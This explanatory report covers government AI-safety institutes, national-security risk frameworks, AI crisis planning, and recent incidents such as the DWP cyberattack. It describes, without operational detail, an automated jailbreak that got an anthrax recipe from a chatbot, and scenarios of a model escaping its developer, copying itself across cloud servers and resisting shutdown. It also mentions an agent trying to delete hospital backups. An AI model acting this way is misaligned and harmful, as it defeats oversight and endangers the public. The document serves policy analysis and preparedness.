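# How governments prepare for rapid and transformative AI progress by building scientific capacity

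## Why governments began to build their own AI expertise

Since 2023, several governments have hired scientists to examine the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom was first, setting up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The United States set up a smaller counterpart in its Commerce Department at about the same time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan. Such a body needs staff, computing power, access to models, test methods and money. Together these make up a government's scientific capacity, its means of measuring and understanding AI for itself. Scientific capacity is one part of state capacity, a government's broader ability to carry out its decisions.

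Governments began to build their own AI expertise because they worried about the speed of AI progress. A statute can take years to pass, while companies release new models every few months. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances.

### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating a menu and writing a computer program. Current examples are the models behind the best paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are ordinary by today's standards.

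Transformative AI is AI, of any technical design, whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. AI that took over most office work, such as payroll, contracts and letters to customers, in every town within a few years could qualify. People disagree about whether and when such AI will arrive, but ministers considered the possibility from the start. In the foreword to the founding document, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, wrote that advanced AI could change labour markets and the economy faster than any earlier technology.

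In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. In a modest version, an engineer goes home and leaves a model to write the code for an experiment, run it overnight and report in the morning which design learned faster. When people no longer take part, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. This matters to governments because the speed of human work would then no longer limit progress. In 2023, the UK government proposed tracking whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones, and the AI Security Institute still lists AI's ability to do its own AI research among the things it studies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion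 among federal agencies*). Wang is describing what specialists call loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Government researchers do something similar when they crash cars with dummies inside to measure what happens to the bodies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with an example from AI. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The safeguard, the part of the system that should have withheld this information, had failed.

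The comparison with car testing applies only to the test itself. American road-safety officials publish their crash data and then set national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. AI companies, by contrast, largely police themselves.

### Taking the companies' word

Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model, so the people who know most about a new one before its release are nearly all employees of the company that made it. In 2023 the British government said that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of the testing took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Developers had no common standard of quality for their tests and no clear channel for reporting their findings to a government. Competition law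 and commercial secrecy also limited what they could tell each other.

A government without its own scientists must take a company's word for what a model can do, even though the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

The company may not know either. Sunak traced the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They said that AI's abilities were accelerating, with large consequences for jobs and national security, and Sunak recalled that the pace "was surprising even to them". If developers are surprised, a government cannot get reliable warning merely by asking them, even if they answer honestly.

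Some tests also require knowledge that companies should not have. An examiner must know how chemical weapons are made to judge whether a model's advice on making one would work, and much of that knowledge is secret. The UK government concluded that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security. This is probably the strongest argument for government testing, since it would hold even if every company were candid and competent.

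The companies welcomed the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had no power to block a release. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, quotes Amodei describing government capacity to measure and monitor AI models as "critical" to managing their risks. It also includes welcoming statements from Altman, Hassabis and executives from Meta and Microsoft.

Hiring scientists has narrowed the knowledge gap between governments and AI companies without closing it. Accounts differ on how much. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Still, Prime Minister Andy Burnham could hear about AI's risks from the government's own scientists, whereas Sunak had heard equivalent news from three chief executives.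 On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham. Its scientists thought that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control of it, and asked for a G-20 agreement in 2027.

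### Knowledge, legal power and adoption

Governments can build the scientific capacity to understand AI, regulate it, or adopt it in public services, and public debate often confuses the three. Suppose that a company is about to release a new model. A government needs scientific capacity to find out whether the model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. Deciding whether the company may release it anyway is a matter of regulation, which requires legal power. Deciding whether a hospital should use it to read scans is a matter of adoption. A country can do well at one of these and badly at the others. For example, it might use AI in every tax office but have nobody who could say what next year's models will be able to do.

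The British government deliberately kept building AI expertise separate from regulation and adoption. In the institute's founding document in 2023, it wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any AI system as "safe", and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in the public sector. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that this job would stay in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The founding document also mentioned the National Health Service's trials of AI for detecting breast cancer, but these are a form of adoption and don't help the state evaluate frontier models.

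Ministers expected the three to support one another. Test results would inform regulation, and safer AI would make public bodies and businesses more willing to use it. But expertise alone does not give a government power over AI companies. AISI still cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and in autumn 2026 it lost early access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked American companies to hold them back.

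The American unit, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also works through voluntary agreements, but its remit is more mixed. In NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assessing how widely foreign AI systems have spread. They also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

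### Founding and renaming, 2023 to 2026

The British body began in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 26 October, Sunak announced a permanent institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November, the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the institute's later account, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the summit that AI "poses significant risks".

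President Joe Biden had just signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. The White House then announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

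Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. On 23 January he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The US institute had been created alongside Biden's order but survived its revocation.

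On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor from a different party, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better fitted a focus on serious risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office.

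In 2023, bias and other social harms were among the institute's four priorities for testing. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Critics saw a turn towards the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) pointed to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. However, the institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. In 2026, the AI Security Institute was still studying how AI might influence people's views and how society could become more resilient as AI spreads, neither of which is a narrow security topic.

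Less than four months later, on 3 June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the US institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read this as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission was unchanged. Both readings fit the facts, since the unit stayed inside NIST and kept its testing role, but its new name signalled help for industry.

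In the latest change, Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence", a term he had used in the title of an order on advanced models signed on 2 June. By 12 October Reuters was calling the testing unit CAISSI in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The White House said the old term undersold the technology. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development".

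CAISSI's name can mislead because, outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI. That definition is broad enough to include an email spam filter, so the name isn't evidence that the government thinks superintelligence has arrived. Usage also remains mixed. Giella found both terms on federal websites in December 2026, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

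### Three positions

People who agree that governments knew too little about AI in 2023 still disagree about what governments should do. Some argue that a government should build scientific capacity first and settle its rules later, because it cannot regulate or respond to emergencies well while it depends on companies for information. Sceptics answer that preparing for transformative AI is premature or misdirected, and draws money and attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Others take the danger seriously but doubt that building capacity will work, because they expect AI to advance faster than any government can hire staff, test systems and act.

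## What preparation involves for national security and for society

Preparing for advanced AI can mean very different jobs. To respond to a model that coaches an amateur through making a nerve agent, a government needs chemists, police and a way to get the model withdrawn. It also needs labour statisticians and a benefits office that can take on thousands of new claimants in a month, in case AI causes a wave of layoffs in insurance offices.

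### Five problems for national security

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, sorted the dangers of advanced AI into five "hard national security problems". The problems concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre presented them to a US Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans.

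A "wonder weapon" would give a decisive advantage to whichever country got it first. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that one cyber-attack could leave the enemy unable to reply in kind. Rivals would then have strong reasons to steal the weapon or build their own.

Systemic shifts would occur as armed forces everywhere adopted AI and the sources of military strength changed. Mitre mentions the contest between hiders and finders. Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because the sea is hard to search. If AI could detect a submarine's faint traces in data from thousands of ocean sensors, those countries would lose their safest deterrent without being attacked. Mitre adds that adopting a military technology has historically mattered more than inventing it, so having the best AI companies would not guarantee the United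 States an advantage.

Mitre's "malicious mentor" is an AI that explains to non-experts, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons. The AISI experts were testing for this when they got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could do some of the building too. The gap between knowing and building is especially small for malware, because all the work happens on a computer.

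An AI might also become an actor in its own right, which Mitre and Predd call the problem of "artificial entities". Mitre describes a model with advanced programming skills that escapes its developer's system and operates across the internet, pursuing aims nobody intended. In the extreme case of such a loss of control, the model resists being turned off because it cannot achieve its aims once it is off.

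The remaining problem, instability, could arise even if AGI is never built. Mitre thinks countries' beliefs about a rival's AI could matter as much as the AI itself. A government that wrongly thought its rival was six months from a wonder weapon might sabotage the rival's data centres, and the rival might retaliate. Exaggerating AI's progress can therefore be as dangerous as missing it, so ministers need scientists who can tell them when a rumour is false.

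Mitre called AGI plausible and its timing uncertain, and gave no odds for any of the five problems. In a video recorded with the testimony, Mitre said national security officials should understand the current technology, since the government is not developing it, and try it themselves with enough computing power to do so properly. Mitre also advised them to plan for contingencies, such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. RAND rehearses such contingencies in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of the most senior members of the US National Security Council.

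### Jobs, services, infrastructure and trust

RAND's five problems leave out much of what AI might do to ordinary life. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, started from ordinary life in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that new laws need institutions with the expertise to act. The story is also a warning, because Narayan admitted that four inspectors were too few for the job.

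Narayan would not promise to stop changes to jobs but said the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost" of them. The promise included no sum, date or measure. To keep it, ministers would have to notice early which jobs were disappearing. National employment figures can stay high while one town loses its call centre and another its payroll firm, so the government would need figures by occupation and place within weeks. It would also need a way to support middle-aged people whose skills nobody was hiring for.

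Public services are vulnerable because millions of people depend on a few computer systems. A family can miss the rent if a benefits website fails. Power, water and food supply are vulnerable for the same reason. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the country would probably face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for old weaknesses that AI can now find.

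A cyberattack can cause damage far from the computers it hits. Pylas (2026) reports in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use. A food inspector would be unlikely to think of checking that software. Pylas does not say that the hackers used AI.

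Public trust is harder to measure. In July, RAND (2026) suggested that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life, and that AI's value will depend on how far its benefits outweigh the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If a government handles a few such incidents badly, people may stop believing its statements or refuse AI that would help them in hospital. Governments can protect trust by explaining incidents honestly and banning the worst abuses. Narayan gives the example of Britain's ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

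The table sets out what each hazard would require of a government.

| Hazard | Know | Prevent | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | How close any company or country is to one | Theft of the model | Keep armed forces working after a first strike |
| Systemic shifts | Which uses of AI change the military balance | Reliance on defences that AI has made obsolete | Adopt useful AI across the armed forces |
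| Empowered non-experts | How much a model helps an amateur | Public access to that help, and to dangerous materials | Trace attackers and treat victims |
| Artificial entities | Whether a model can escape or resist shutdown | Escape from the developer's systems | Find the copies and switch them off |
| Instability | What rivals can really do | False alarms | Talk to rivals quickly in a crisis |
| Job losses | Which jobs are going, and where | Mass layoffs without notice | Pay and retrain people |
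| Failing public services | Which systems millions depend on | Break-ins through known flaws | Serve people by phone or in person |
| Failing infrastructure | Which weaknesses AI can find | One failure spreading to other sectors | Restore power, water and food supply |
| Loss of public trust | What people have experienced | Abuses such as faked intimate images | Explain incidents quickly and accurately |

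Scientific capacity supplies much of the "know" column. Most of the "do" column is long-standing work for soldiers, doctors, engineers and benefits staff. For example, if a benefits website went down, a government without spare telephone operators would do badly even if it had excellent AI scientists.

### Capability-based planning

No government can afford everything in that table, so each has to choose. The usual method is a risk register, a list that ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method suits AI badly because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ enormously. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge extremely unlikely.

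Even a good guess about which risks are likely can mislead planners. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the plans had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

Capability-based planning starts by identifying what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises. Defence planners have used it for decades, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to build a national list of capabilities in the 2000s. Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI in four steps.

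They began with a library of 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers) in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber-attacks. For each class they chose three questions with two possible answers each. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. That gives eight combinations, and the team looked for scenarios to cover them all. Where several fitted, they took the more severe. They wanted variety because too many scenarios of one kind would skew the plan. Of the 15 scenarios behind the American list, 12 concerned terrorism, and the list leaned towards terrorism as a result.

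Next, the team listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "compute", the computing power an AI runs on.

Raters then judge each capability in each scenario, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

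They also score each action from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and externalities. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities are the damage the action itself does, from ordinary running costs to harm that lasts for years.

Finally, a government picks a rule that fits its strategy and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes that rule. A cautious government might accept only actions that harm nobody, while another might want only actions that stop a crisis outright. If a capability does well under every rule, ministers can start building it before they agree on a strategy.

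#### One scenario, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues mention a case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need. They publish no scores for this case, so the timeline and scores below are only illustrative.

Suppose an AI model escapes its developer's control on a Friday night. By Saturday morning it is running on servers at three cloud companies, and by Monday there are copies in a dozen countries. It would help if the government could order the cloud companies to switch off the machines running it, put one agency in charge, and get the developer, the cloud companies and the intelligence services on the same call.

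The raters look for the earliest moment at which there is a need, a well-meaning government would know enough to act, and the action would reach its target. For the cut-off, that is Saturday morning, if somebody has noticed by then. It could end the crisis on Saturday, so they rate its effectiveness 3. Other customers of the three companies might temporarily lose service, so they rate its damage 2. They consider it necessary because nothing else would stop the copies.

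But the cut-off is not ready to use. A government with neither the legal power nor a reachable contact at each company could not arrange it before Monday, and by then it would no longer reach every copy. The government would have to prepare this capability in advance.

Putting an agency in charge stops nothing by itself, so its effectiveness is 2. It costs little more than staff time, so its damage is 1. It is also necessary, because otherwise nobody has the job of giving the order. If the crisis counts as a global catastrophe but not a threat to human existence, the five rules give these results:

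| Rule | What it requires | Cut-off | Agency in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, damage at most 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, damage at most 2 | Passes | Fails |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, damage 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, in scenarios that threaten human existence | Does not count | Does not count |

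Planners would repeat this for every scenario and rank the capabilities by how often they passed.

#### What the pilot found

In the team's pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions passed that rule in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI's deployment passed in 32%, more than any other capability.

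The team also measured the gap between what each class of crisis would require and what a competent government could improvise. Loss of control had the widest gap, at 62%, followed by concentration of power at 57%, biology at 38% and cyber-attacks at 36%. This order is plausible because states already have laboratories, hospitals and cyber agencies but have never had to hunt for an escaped AI model. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the pilot's 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had built most of them might still fail.

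These numbers are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative. A full exercise would take thousands of judgements. Different researchers would also have picked different scenarios, and counting every scenario equally is a choice about what matters. The method also gives no guidance on when a government should act.

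The agreement between the five rules is also less impressive than it looks. Three of them require a capability to be at least partly effective and to meet one further condition, so a moderately useful capability with few side effects will tend to do well under all three.

The practical advice is better supported than the scores. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and to check their working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps require few resources, and past crises support taking them early. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built their response networks only during the emergency.

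### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The United States improvised again in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large-scale cyber-attacks by itself. In the days after the release, the White House hurriedly set up a multi-agency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

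Nobody had attacked anything yet, so the release was a fairly gentle test of readiness. By IFP's account, the government did poorly, even though it had received more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this level. A lack of warning therefore cannot fully explain the result. Without knowing the release date, officials could have decided in advance who would convene the banks and arranged for the cyber agency to get early access to any model with unusual hacking skills.

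IFP concludes instead that Congress should give much more money to the government's testing unit, then still called CAISI. IFP described the episode while arguing for that money, so it had a reason to stress the disorder. A bigger unit could have told ministers more precisely what Mythos could do. It is less clear that a bigger unit would have got the model to the cyber agency sooner, although IFP's plan does include staff to pass findings to other agencies and to industry.

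Those staff would also help set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats, which the Trump administration had proposed in July 2025. If hackers used AI to find a flaw in one bank's software, the bank would report it, and the centre would alert other banks and utilities so they could fix the same flaw. Such a centre would have been useful in the Mythos episode, since the bank chiefs were presumably called in to get defences repaired before criminals had similar tools.

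### The attack on Britain's benefits system, November 2026

Britain's test was a real attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits and spends more than any other British department. On the night of Thursday 26 November, DWP detected suspicious activity in its systems and took several online services down. The next morning, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) called the shutdown a precaution and said that DWP would pay benefits and pensions as normal. On Saturday, DWP confirmed that the incident was a deliberate attack.

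The shutdown locked all 8.4 million claimants out of their online accounts for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to a report by The Independent cited in Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). Self-employed claimants, who must report their earnings every month, could no longer do so online and had to go to a jobcentre or wait for a case manager to call. Ministers described these arrangements on 7 December in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

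Universal Credit was back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, but Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* lists pensions and personal independence payments (a disability benefit) as still offline that day.

In the written answer, the department said that it had followed "well-rehearsed plans", and the main facts support this. It acted quickly, payments continued, and staff were ready to do by hand what the website could not. However, Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) records that some claimants reported late or missing payments, and that the department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines.

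The defence also caused disruption, because the department itself switched the services off to contain the attack. In the terms of capability-based planning, this containment was effective but had large externalities. A hacker who mainly wanted to cause disruption might count a week's shutdown as a success.

The government was less clear about AI's role in the attack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, compared the official statements of 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said that the government was "confirming" it. His office said only that the evidence "suggested" AI. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told the Commons that his department believed AI had been used. None of them said what the AI had done,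 or whether it had helped human hackers or acted alone. The government also did not name a suspect or say which agency had made the judgement about AI.

The attack is therefore good evidence about Britain's readiness for a serious cyber-attack, but not about what AI can now do. The wider trend is clearer. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the NCSC had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the NCSC stressed that such attacks were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that organisations needed to get the basics right. If so, much of the preparation for AI-assisted hacking is ordinary security work that organisations have put off for years.

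### What Britain has put in place

Some of that work had begun before the attack. On 12 October the government announced that two pilots using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government plans to extend the programme. The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because "potential" vulnerabilities may include flaws that no hacker could have used, and the total does not show how many serious ones remain.

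The same announcement covered incidents that AI agents themselves cause. The NCSC and AISI are working out how the state should respond, because such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally plan for. The government is also looking at how to collect reports of near misses, events that could have done harm but did not. If an AI agent tried to delete a hospital's backup files and failed only because it lacked the password, nobody would be hurt, but other hospitals would want to know. In October the government was still only planning to examine the idea and had left the details for later.

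Mengesha and colleagues noticed that no single body in Britain had the job of working out, across all departments, which capabilities the state would need in an AI crisis. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The committee could assign that job to somebody.

The main legal measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the bill will toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the rules will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would explore changes to the bill to deal with loss of control.

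But when hackers attacked the DWP, the bill did not clearly cover government services. Ministers responded by promising an amendment that commits them to review whether it should. A water company would therefore face a legal deadline for reporting such an attack, but the DWP, which pays state pensions, might not.

The autumn Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber-defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Before the Budget, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported plans to spend £165 million on biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory, and to give AISI more money. *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) presented the package as help for British AI companies as well as protection from threats,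 so part of it pays for growth and adoption.

The National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for protecting the wider economy, came out on 9 December. It contains more than 40 measures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026). The government will ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers, and require medium-sized and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. It will also change the law so that security companies can test an organisation's defences without fear of prosecution.

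The Budget allocated £194 million to this work, though that sum probably overlaps with the £500 million. Of the £194 million, £60 million is for a national "Cyber Shield", which NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as a programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. Separately, the Ministry of Defence will get £2.5 billion over four years for its cyber capabilities, including the means to attack Britain's adversaries.

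Many of these measures would make sense even if AI stopped improving. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, made a similar point in remarks released for the launch, saying that AI was exposing weaknesses that had existed "for far too long" and that guardrails on AI alone would not fix them. The government had first meant to publish the plan by the end of 2025. According to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026), the plan was nearly ready in July 2026, but the launch slipped again when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. The plan was published almost two weeks after the attack on the DWP.

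## The case for building capacity before deciding on rules

People who want governments to build scientific capacity first are responding to a problem much older than modern AI, which Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time they can, the technology is often so embedded in the economy that changing it is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", in Collingridge's words as quoted by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018).

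A town with twenty cars could easily have kept them out of its centre, but nobody there would have known about smog. Fifty years later the residents know about smog, but restricting cars is harder because most of them drive to work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses the politics of this later stage, when people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to a technology and groups with an interest in its survival obstruct attempts to control it.

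Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Supporters of building capacity before setting rules apply this idea to AI law. They argue that nobody can write the right rules yet, so a government should prepare to write them quickly and well later.

### Four premises

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, is the fullest statement of this position. They use "optionality" to mean keeping many future policy choices open by building the means to act before deciding whether to act. The idea resembles a financial option, where an investor pays a fee today for the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares later at a fixed price. Here the government acquires staff, information and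 legal authority, and holds off on strict rules until it clearly needs them.

The argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
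4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first premise but leave it to the wider debate about AI's future. Even someone who thinks transformative AI will probably not arrive by 2036 can accept the premise, which is only that it might. In a preview draft, they also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. They later dropped that assumption, so people who expect the risks to outweigh the benefits can also accept the argument.

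The second premise is their reason for not regulating AI strictly now. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and bad rules are hard to remove. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Rules also need people who can enforce them. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe would regulate AI without the expertise to do so.

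Winter and Bullock aim the third premise at people who would leave AI to the market. They point out that even a committed libertarian would struggle to defend the private purchase of nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will step in, and unprepared ones will probably do so clumsily. The comparison works only if AI becomes that important, so anyone who doubts the first premise can doubt this one too.

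The fourth premise is partly right. A determined government can assemble a first team quickly, but secure facilities take longer. Britain went from a new taskforce to a permanent institute in about seven months in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a plan for enlarging the American testing unit, allows more than 18 months for the unit to reach full strength. Construction of its most secure computing facility would begin only after a year.

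Governments also tend to start late. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock put information first. They distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make companies share it confidentially with a government agency. For instance, a company could publish its general policy on dangerous models but send only the agency the detailed results of tests on whether its models could help people make weapons. California and New York have passed transparency laws, but Winter and Bullock think detailed reports should go to the federal government, because states generally lack the means to secure and use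 them.

Governments can also learn about dangers from whistleblowers. Most existing law protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law, which is little help in AI, where few laws apply. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview. Releasing a model with its hacking skills without warning would probably have been legal, so an engineer who reported such a plan to the government might have had no protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even if nobody had broken a law.

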